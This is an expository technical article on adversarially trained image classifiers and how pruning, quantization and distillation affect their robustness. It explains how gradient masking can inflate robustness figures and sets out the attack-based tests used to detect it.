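# Pruning, quantization and distillation of adversarially trained neural networks

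## Background: adversarial training and the three ways to shrink a network

An image classifier is a function that turns the pixel values of a picture into a label. In a neural network, this function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, which are set by training on labelled pictures. Networks trained this way are accurate, but an attacker can change the label they give a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered pictures, remains among the most successful defences. It is slower than ordinary training, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and seems to need larger networks.

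That last drawback matters because many of the devices that run classifiers have little memory and power. Engineers shrink networks for these devices by pruning (removing weights), quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) and distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one). In their basic forms, these methods are designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, without considering attacks.

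### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, and they found a barely visible one for every picture and every network they tried. Random changes are far less harmful. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hard to read, but it classified none correctly after much smaller optimized changes. The examples also transferred between networks, and a good share of those made for one network fooled another with a different design or different training pictures.

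Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the way small changes to many inputs add up. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input values. Shifting each one this way by 8/255, about 3% of its range, moves the sum by about 96 times the average weight size. The same reasoning gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the picture and shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ according to the gradient's sign.

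### The training objective and the PGD attack

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most by which the attacker may change any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a minimum over a maximum:

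$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $L$ the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The inner maximum is an attack on one image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), in effect FGSM in many small steps:

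$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 8$, both measured in brightness levels. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training update with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

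Their case for this procedure was partly empirical. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a weight update computed at the true inner maximum reduces the outer objective, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds here. They did show that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. That was somewhat optimistic, since AutoAttack, a later ensemble of four attacks, typically finds more errors than PGD.

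### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy under PGD, while adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%.

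Accuracy under attack should be reported with the name of the attack, because it depends on which attack is used. The same adversarially trained network had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Any such figure is an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. The bound can be very loose if the network has gradient masking, a defect that leaves attacks without useful gradients.

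Certified accuracy bounds the same quantity from below. It is the share of test pictures that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. One family of methods proves this by computing an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a pruning method for robust networks, reports all three measures under the names benign, empirical robust and verified robust accuracy.

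### Why robustness seems to need size

Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust classifier generally needs more capacity than a standard one. In their two-dimensional example, a straight line separates two classes of points, and an attacker may move each point anywhere within a square with sides of $2\epsilon$ centered on it. The line cuts through some of the squares, and the attacker can create an adversarial example by moving any of those points across it. A robust boundary has to pass between the squares, so it has to bend, and a function with more bends generally needs more weights.

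They tested it first on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by doubling a very small network again and again. The smallest versions failed outright under PGD training and assigned every picture to the same class, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they compared a simple network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The revised version of their paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), has these figures:

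| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Under PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. The adversarial loss on the training images fell about fiftyfold, from 1.11 to 0.0218. The 2017 evidence is therefore strong that a small network cannot fit adversarially perturbed training images, but much weaker that a large one resists attacks on new images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier enlarged their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer for adversarial training. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training.

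*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews experiments on how compression affects robustness and finds that their results conflict. In some, smaller networks resisted attacks better, and in others they did worse.

### Who needs both

Pavlitska and colleagues name driving, facial recognition and medicine as fields where the risk from attacks is especially high. In a car or a robot, the classifier also has to run on board, and its mistakes can affect later stages of the system. *Recti-Q* (2026) points out that unstable features in a quantized vision system can disrupt trajectory prediction and motion planning.

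*ARMOR* (2026), for example, compresses a network that recognizes targets in radar images so that it can run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. It removes whole structures from the network, runs a few epochs of adversarial training to repair the damage, and converts the weights and activations to 8 bits. It then tests each candidate with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, and the user picks one from those with the best trade-offs between robustness and speed.

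Compression alone does not make a network robust. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked networks that decode brain signals for brain-computer interfaces. One network, EEGNet, had a PGD accuracy between 22% and 24% at a budget of 0.005, whether they left it at full precision, pruned half its weights or quantized it to 8 bits.

A small adversarially trained network can keep most of its robustness after pruning, at least on an easy task. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, studied networks for brain-inspired chips, which must be compact and robust and also tolerate weights that get stuck at zero. They pruned a three-layer MNIST network and retrained it. PGD accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.3$ was 91.2% with all weights and 89.6% with 80% of them removed, a gap not much larger than the spread between their five runs. However,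 MNIST is an easy dataset, and a network can have far more weights than it needs to classify the digits.

### Pruning

Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. A zero removes the weight and a one keeps it. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark, state the general problem for a network with $p$ weights of which at most $k$ may stay:

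$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p}\; \sum_i L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. For a robust network, $L$ is the loss on adversarial images.

Choosing which weights to keep is a combinatorial problem. A network with only 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep exactly ten, and gradient descent cannot move between them because each mask entry is either zero or one. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, and the oldest popular one deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least.

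The classical pruning sequence has three stages. Pretraining produces a dense network, one with all its weights. Pruning then fixes the mask, which marks the weights to remove. Fine-tuning trains the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy, while the removed ones stay at zero. Piras and colleagues found that most methods for robust networks that follow this sequence use PGD adversarial training both before and after pruning. Other methods choose the mask before training or adjust it throughout training.

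Unstructured pruning removes single weights, while structured pruning removes whole filters or channels. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning speed up matrix multiplication only if the hardware or software can skip them. The survey *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) makes the same point about energy.

### Quantization

Networks normally train with 32-bit numbers. A uniform quantizer replaces them with whole-number multiples of a step size $s$, which a chip can store and multiply as small integers. In the symmetric version that Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe, a value $x$ stored in $b$ bits becomes

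$$q(x) = s \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\big)$$

where clamp cuts off anything outside the two limits. Take a weight of 0.37, four bits and a step of 0.1. Dividing gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, so the chip stores the integer 4 and computes with 0.4. The rounding error is 0.03, and it can never exceed half a step. A weight of 0.93 fares worse. It rounds to 9, but four bits reach only from −8 to 7, so it comes out as 0.7, with a clipping error of 0.23. A larger step would reduce the clipping and coarsen the rounding everywhere else. Eight bits ease the conflict: with a step of 0.00625 they cover nearly the same range as before, and 0.37 becomes 0.36875.

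Nagel and colleagues estimate that quantizing from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The saving in computation requires quantizing both the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network with little or no data. It is usually enough at 8 bits, at least when only clean accuracy matters. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network trains, which takes labelled data and more computation but makes lower bit widths usable.

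### The straight-through estimator

Quantization-aware training runs into a difficulty with gradients. Training adjusts a weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, and a tiny change almost never alters a rounded value. The graph of the rounding function is a staircase, its slope is zero nearly everywhere, and the weight would never move. The straight-through estimator keeps the staircase in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. *Effective Quantization Methods for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) writes the rule in two lines, with $p$ for the precise value, $q$ for the rounded one and $c$ for the loss:

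$$\text{forward: } q = Q(p) \qquad\qquad \text{backward: } \frac{\partial c}{\partial p} \leftarrow \frac{\partial c}{\partial q}$$

In the four-bit example, the training program keeps the precise value, 0.37, in memory and computes the loss with the rounded value, 0.4. If the gradient at 0.4 gives a decrease of 0.01, the program subtracts that from 0.37. After three such updates the precise value is 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, so the network's weight changes from 0.4 to 0.3.

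Learned masks need the same trick, since keeping or dropping a weight is also a step function. In HYDRA, every weight has a score. The forward pass uses only the $k$ weights whose scores are largest in magnitude, but the backward pass updates all the scores, so a dropped weight can return later.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) named the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It also noted that the resulting gradient is biased. The gradient has the right sign for a single layer, but this is not guaranteed through several layers. Some papers, including *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), reserve the name for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of random neurons. In work on compression, it nearly always means simply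 substituting another gradient for that of the rounding function. An attacker who needs gradients through a quantized network faces the same problem, that the rounding function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and this is one way that gradient masking arises.

### Distillation

Distillation leaves the large network, the teacher, as it is and trains a separate small one, the student, to reproduce its outputs. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, a logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a temperature $T$:

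$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 6, 3 and 0, the usual temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. A temperature of 3 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the higher temperature makes the differences between the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes much clearer to the student. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that a picture with two likely classes probably lies close to the boundary between them, information that a label alone does not contain.

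The student's loss combines imitation with the true labels:

$$L_{\text{student}} = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. Here $p$ comes from the teacher and $q$ from the student. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradients of the imitation term by roughly that factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels.

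On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues' teacher network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 after distillation at a temperature of 20. The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each of two layers, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well, but with 30 units per layer the best range was 2.5 to 4. Lower temperatures give less weight to classes to which the teacher assigns very low probabilities, and Hinton and colleagues took the result as a strong hint that ignoring those classes can help a student too small to copy everything. These results are all for clean images, and nothing in the basic loss makes the student match the teacher's outputs on adversarial ones.

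## Testing whether a compressed network is robust

Compression can damage the gradients that most attacks follow. An attack then succeeds less often, although the network is no safer.

A rise in robust accuracy after compression is a reason to test again. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) rounded an adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, to 4 bits without retraining it. Its accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 46.43% to 47.84%. They report only PGD figures for this comparison, so the rise may have occurred because PGD works less well on the quantized network, not because the network is more robust.

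### How compression hides gradients

An attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The chain rule gives this gradient as the product of all the layers' slopes. If a layer rounds its activations, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. Rounding the weights or applying a fixed pruning mask does not have this effect, because the weights and the mask stay constant during an attack.

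Large output margins can hide the gradient in any network. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its softmax probability and $y$ the true class. Suppose there are only two classes and the true one leads by a margin of $m$. The wrong class then has probability $1/(1+e^m)$, and the formula reduces to

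$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

A margin of 10 scales the gradient by about 0.000045. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient doesn't weaken the attack, but one that rounds to zero does. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. The first term of the gradient is then zero, and the attack can use what remains to raise the wrong class's logit but not to lower the true class's. Beyond a margin of about 104, the wrong class's probability also underflows to zero, which leaves the attack with no gradient.

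*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) attributes the apparent robustness of binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, to vanishing gradients. Full-precision training starts from random weights scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer, and binary weights cannot preserve that scale. The problem did not appear in the paper's experiments on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the others.

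### The tests, in order

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five symptoms of masked gradients. The tests below check for all five and add attacks that can succeed despite the masking. They are worth running on the dense network too, since some of the symptoms mean little without a comparison.

| Step | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
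| 1 | AutoAttack | Accuracy drops further below the PGD figure than it does for the dense network |
| 2 | PGD with at least 100 steps and several restarts | One-step FGSM beats PGD, or accuracy keeps falling with each restart |
| 3 | A gradient-free attack | It finds adversarial examples that PGD missed |
| 4 | Transfer from the dense network | Borrowed examples work better than a direct attack |
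| 5 | A curve over budgets | Accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows |
| 6 | An adaptive attack | Accuracy falls once the attack allows for randomness or rounding |

AutoAttack comes first because it needs no tuning. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. One of the two attacks climbs the cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations. The other uses a variant of the difference of logits ratio, a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be immune to large margins:

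$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_y}{g}$$

Here $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $g$ is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 60 and the next two have 40 and 20, the loss is −0.5. Logits of 6, 4 and 2 give the same loss, so multiplying every logit by ten does not hide a weakness from the attack. AutoAttack aims this attack and FAB at nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

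Croce and Hein ran the attack ensemble on more than 50 published classifiers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported for all but two, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They proposed the ensemble as the minimum test for a new defence, so five more steps follow.

Restarts show whether PGD has converged. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked a VGG-16 (an older classifier design) that had binary weights and activations and no adversarial training. Its accuracy was 78.01% when PGD ran from one random point per image and 59.26% when it ran from 20. A 19-point drop from extra restarts means the search is still far from finished. The full-precision version had 0.04% accuracy after a single run.

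Square Attack already covers part of the third step. SPSA, which estimates a gradient by changing all the pixels at random and comparing the outputs, is a useful addition for quantized networks. Random sampling can also help check a gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget, which should not reveal an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none.

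In a transfer test, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the dense full-precision network and tries them on the compressed one. Attacking the compressed network directly should work better, because the attacker has more information about it. On Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks, the direct attack did worse than the transfer attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. A failed transfer attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because adversarial examples often transfer poorly between networks of different bit widths.

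The robustness curve shows robust accuracy at many perturbation budgets. At a budget of 128/255 per pixel value, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no fixed classifier can score above 10% on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10. A higher figure means the attack is broken. Running PGD or AutoAttack separately at each budget takes a lot of compute. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network on each picture, so a single run gives the whole curve.

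### Attacks adapted to rounding and randomness

For the last step, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator from quantization-aware training if the compressed network rounds activations. Athalye and colleagues generalized this to any layer without useful gradients by replacing the layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only. When they used the approximation in both passes, the attack was much weaker in one case and useless in another.

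Random networks need expectation over transformation, an attack that averages gradients. If the network's random choices are $r$, one pass gives the gradient for one choice only, and the next pass may use another. The attacker wants a picture that fools the network on average, and can estimate that gradient from $n$ samples:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x), y\big)$$

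Each step then takes $n$ times as much computation. Averaging also does not guarantee the strongest attack. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that a ResNet-18 that switches at random between subnetworks had 57.59% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients but 51.92% under AutoAttack.

Showing none of the five warning signs does not prove that a network is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize treating the signs as a conclusive test, because some networks with masked gradients do not show them. Gupta and Ajanthan found a partial example, a binary network that failed the tests on attack steps and transfer but whose accuracy fell normally as the perturbation budget grew. They suspected that PGD's random starting point was responsible.

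### Early claims and their failure

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, reported that networks with binary weights and activations resisted attacks. Their evidence came only from MNIST, and their networks rounded at random, so an attacker got a different gradient on every pass. Li and colleagues attribute the result to masked gradients. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, argued that testing such networks required attacks designed specifically for them, and built one using integer programming. It worked well on MNIST but was too slow for large networks.

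Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, defended networks by dropping activations at random on each run, leaving the weights unchanged. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each layer makes $r$ random draws from its activations, picking activation $j$ on each draw with a probability $p_j$ proportional to its size, and sets to zero any that it never picks. Activation $j$ survives with probability $1-(1-p_j)^r$, and the layer divides each surviving activation by this probability to keep the average output unchanged.

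With three draws from a layer whose activations are 6, 3 and 1, the largest activation survives 94% of the time and the smallest 27%. When the smallest survives, the layer passes it on as 3.7 instead of 1. The gradient from a single pass reflects only the activations that happened to survive.

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning as a way to make a trained network robust without fine-tuning. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255. They examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference, including this one, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy.

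Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated the effect of rounding the weights from that of rounding the activations. They gave CIFAR-10 networks quantization-aware training without adversarial examples and then attacked them in five ways. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
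|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 18% |
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| SPSA (gradient-free) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| ZOO (gradient-free) | 0% | 0% | 56% | 73% |

Binary weights alone made no real difference. When activations were also binary, accuracy was 66% under BIM but only 16% under SPSA at the same budget, so most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which used straight-through gradients, reduced accuracy further, but it has no fixed budget and made larger changes to the inputs.

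The ZOO results show that gradient masking can weaken even an attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients. ZOO estimates the slope for one pixel at a time by raising and lowering its value slightly and comparing the outputs. The estimate is zero if neither change pushes an activation over a rounding threshold, but very large if one does, because the output jumps. At 4 bits, the network kept 73% accuracy under ZOO but only 6% under BIM, so using ZOO as the only gradient-free test would have made the network look much more robust than it was.

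Gupta and Ajanthan did find masking in networks with binary weights and full-precision activations. They had rounded every layer, whereas Bernhard and colleagues had kept the first and last at full precision, which may explain the difference. Their remedy was to multiply all the logits by a positive number $\beta$ before computing the loss. This leaves the predicted class unchanged, and in the two-class case it changes the scale of the gradient to

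$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta m}}$$

At a margin of 100, the scale is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ with $\beta = 1$ but 0.0027 with $\beta = 0.01$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.0001 shrinks the scale to 0.00005, so the attacker has to find a value in between. One of the two proposed methods sets $\beta$ from the network's average sensitivity to its input and keeps the true class's probability below 99%. The other searches for the $\beta$ at which each picture's gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the input.

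The PGD attack reduced the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights to between 9% and 47%. PGD with rescaled logits reduced all five to 0.00%. A VGG-16 with both binary weights and binary activations kept 78.01% accuracy under the original attack but only 0.01% when the logits were rescaled.

None of these networks was adversarially trained. Gupta and Ajanthan also trained three versions of a binary-weight ResNet-18 on PGD examples. Rescaling lowered their accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 points, and that of the full-precision network by 1.6. Most of the measured robustness therefore remained, and large margins seem to be a minor problem in networks trained against attacks. A badly chosen $\beta$, however, made the attack weaker than it was with unscaled logits. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 raised PGD accuracy on one binary network from 41.29% to 54.24%.

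### How pruning papers tested their methods

Piras and colleagues checked how 26 methods for pruning robust networks had been evaluated. They counted nine that had been tested with AutoAttack. The other 17 had been tested mainly with PGD, in three cases with fewer than ten steps. The count of nine is slightly low, because their table lists ten methods as tested with AutoAttack, two of them from one paper, and they missed the AutoAttack results of Fu and colleagues. Even the papers that used AutoAttack often ran it on a few selected networks and relied on PGD for the rest.

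To see how much this mattered, Piras and colleagues used the 11 methods with usable code to train and prune new networks, ran AutoAttack on them at 8/255, and compared the results with PGD figures from the original papers. The comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 includes four unstructured pruning methods. RADMM uses an optimization solver to push weights toward zero before removing them, Robust Bird finds its mask early in training, TwinRep trains each weight as a product of two numbers, and Flying Bird removes and restores weights throughout training.

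| Method | Sparsity | PGD accuracy in the original paper | AutoAttack accuracy on the new network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 93.75% (new network: 90%) | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| TwinRep | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
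| Flying Bird | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |

With VGG-16 and structured pruning included, the differences range from about 2 to 6 points. Piras and colleagues conclude that the papers overestimated robustness. This matters when choosing a method, because a network with 49% accuracy under PGD may have only 43% under a better attack.

The differences in the table do not show that pruning masked the gradients, because the two columns describe different networks as well as different attacks, and retraining alone can change the result. When Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results of two other methods, their figures differed from the originals by about 5 and 15 points. Dense networks also lose accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD. Fu and colleagues measured 50.19% for an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 under PGD with 20 steps and 46.39% under AutoAttack.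 That is a drop of 3.8 points, compared with an average of 4.6 for the seven differences in the table.

That leaves less than a point on average for pruning and retraining together, although TwinRep's gaps are large enough to investigate further. A direct test would be to run both attacks on a dense network before and after pruning it, and check whether the gap widens.

### Why one budget is not enough

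Piras and colleagues also used a minimum-norm attack called FMN to plot robustness curves for three of the best methods: Flying Bird, HYDRA and HARP, which learns how many weights to keep in each layer as well as which ones. They tuned the attack's settings for each network on 2,048 pictures, then used the best settings to attack the remaining test pictures.

HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, Flying Bird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger budgets. Part of the reason is that the methods started from different clean accuracies, which are their robust accuracies at a budget of zero. For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy was 83.38% for HARP, 80.69% for Flying Bird and 76.74% for HYDRA. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, these fell to 45.40%, 46.49% and 43.34%. HARP had lost 38 points and HYDRA 33, which cut HARP's lead over HYDRA from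 about 7 points to 2, and HYDRA overtook both other methods at larger budgets.

These rankings matter when the expected attacker differs from the standard one. Someone who needs protection against changes of 2/255 should compare networks at that budget, where clean accuracy counts for more, and may well prefer a network that comes second at 8/255. Among the original papers for the 26 methods, only HYDRA's reported results across a range of budgets, giving PGD accuracies at a few separate points.

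## Why removing parameters can raise or lower robustness

A small change to an image passes through every layer of a network, and each layer can enlarge or shrink it. Pruning reduces the total size of a layer's weights, which tends to make the layer enlarge the change less. But pruning can also concentrate most of the layer's effect in a few neurons or directions, which tends to make the layer enlarge the change more. Pruning can therefore raise or lower robustness, and fine-tuning afterward can alter both effects.

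### Bounding the amplification

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. Suppose the true class $y$ leads class $k$ by a logit margin $z_y - z_k$, and let $L_k$ be the Lipschitz constant of that margin near the picture $x$. Within that neighbourhood, a perturbation $\delta$ cannot change the prediction if

$$\|\delta\| < \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{L_k}$$

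With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10 for every rival class, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction. The margin matters as much as the constant, since halving every weight in the last layer halves both and leaves the network equally robust. For this reason, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) links a lower constant to greater robustness only when the margins are held fixed.

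Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so theorists usually work with an upper bound, the product of the layers' operator norms:

$$L \le \|W^{d}\|\;\|W^{d-1}\|\cdots\|W^{1}\|$$

The operator norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen its input. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and cannot enlarge a change in its input. The product of the layers' operator norms therefore limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. It also limits how far rounding errors can grow in a quantized network.

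The norm depends on what the attacker's budget limits. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (an $\ell_2$ attack), the norm is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, for example to 8/255 (an $\ell_\infty$ attack), the norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, where each row holds one neuron's weights.

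Deleting a weight can raise a matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, although it can never raise a row's sum of absolute values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every input by a factor of 1.41. Replacing the −1 with 0 raises the largest factor to 1.62.

### The argument for a benefit

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) begins with linear classifiers. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same Euclidean length as a single weight of 1, but an attacker who can change every input by $\epsilon$ can move the first weighted sum by $10\epsilon$ and the second by only $\epsilon$. Sparsity therefore helps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An $\ell_2$ attacker can move both sums equally far, so sparsity has no such advantage in that case.

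For deep ReLU networks they proved a bound that covers both kinds of attack:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le c\,\big(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{d-1})\big)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of weights removed from layer $j$, $c$ is a product of norms of the unpruned weights, and $\eta$ increases with each $\alpha_j$. More sparsity therefore lowers the bound on amplification. The theorem assumes that pruning removes each weight with equal probability, independently of the others, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. But practical methods choose which weights to remove and then fine-tune the rest.

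The guaranteed reduction is also tiny. In the proof sketch, $\eta$ comes from the chance that random removal deactivates every neuron in the last hidden layer, which would make the output constant. At 90% sparsity, a neuron with 300 active inputs has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of losing them all, and every neuron in the layer must be deactivated at once.

Pruning may raise robustness by limiting how much a layer can amplify a perturbation. This amplification is at most the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Randomly removing 90% of the weights cuts the expected squared norm to a tenth, so the norm falls to about 32% of its original value. However, the classification margins shrink too, and fine-tuning can make the remaining weights larger.

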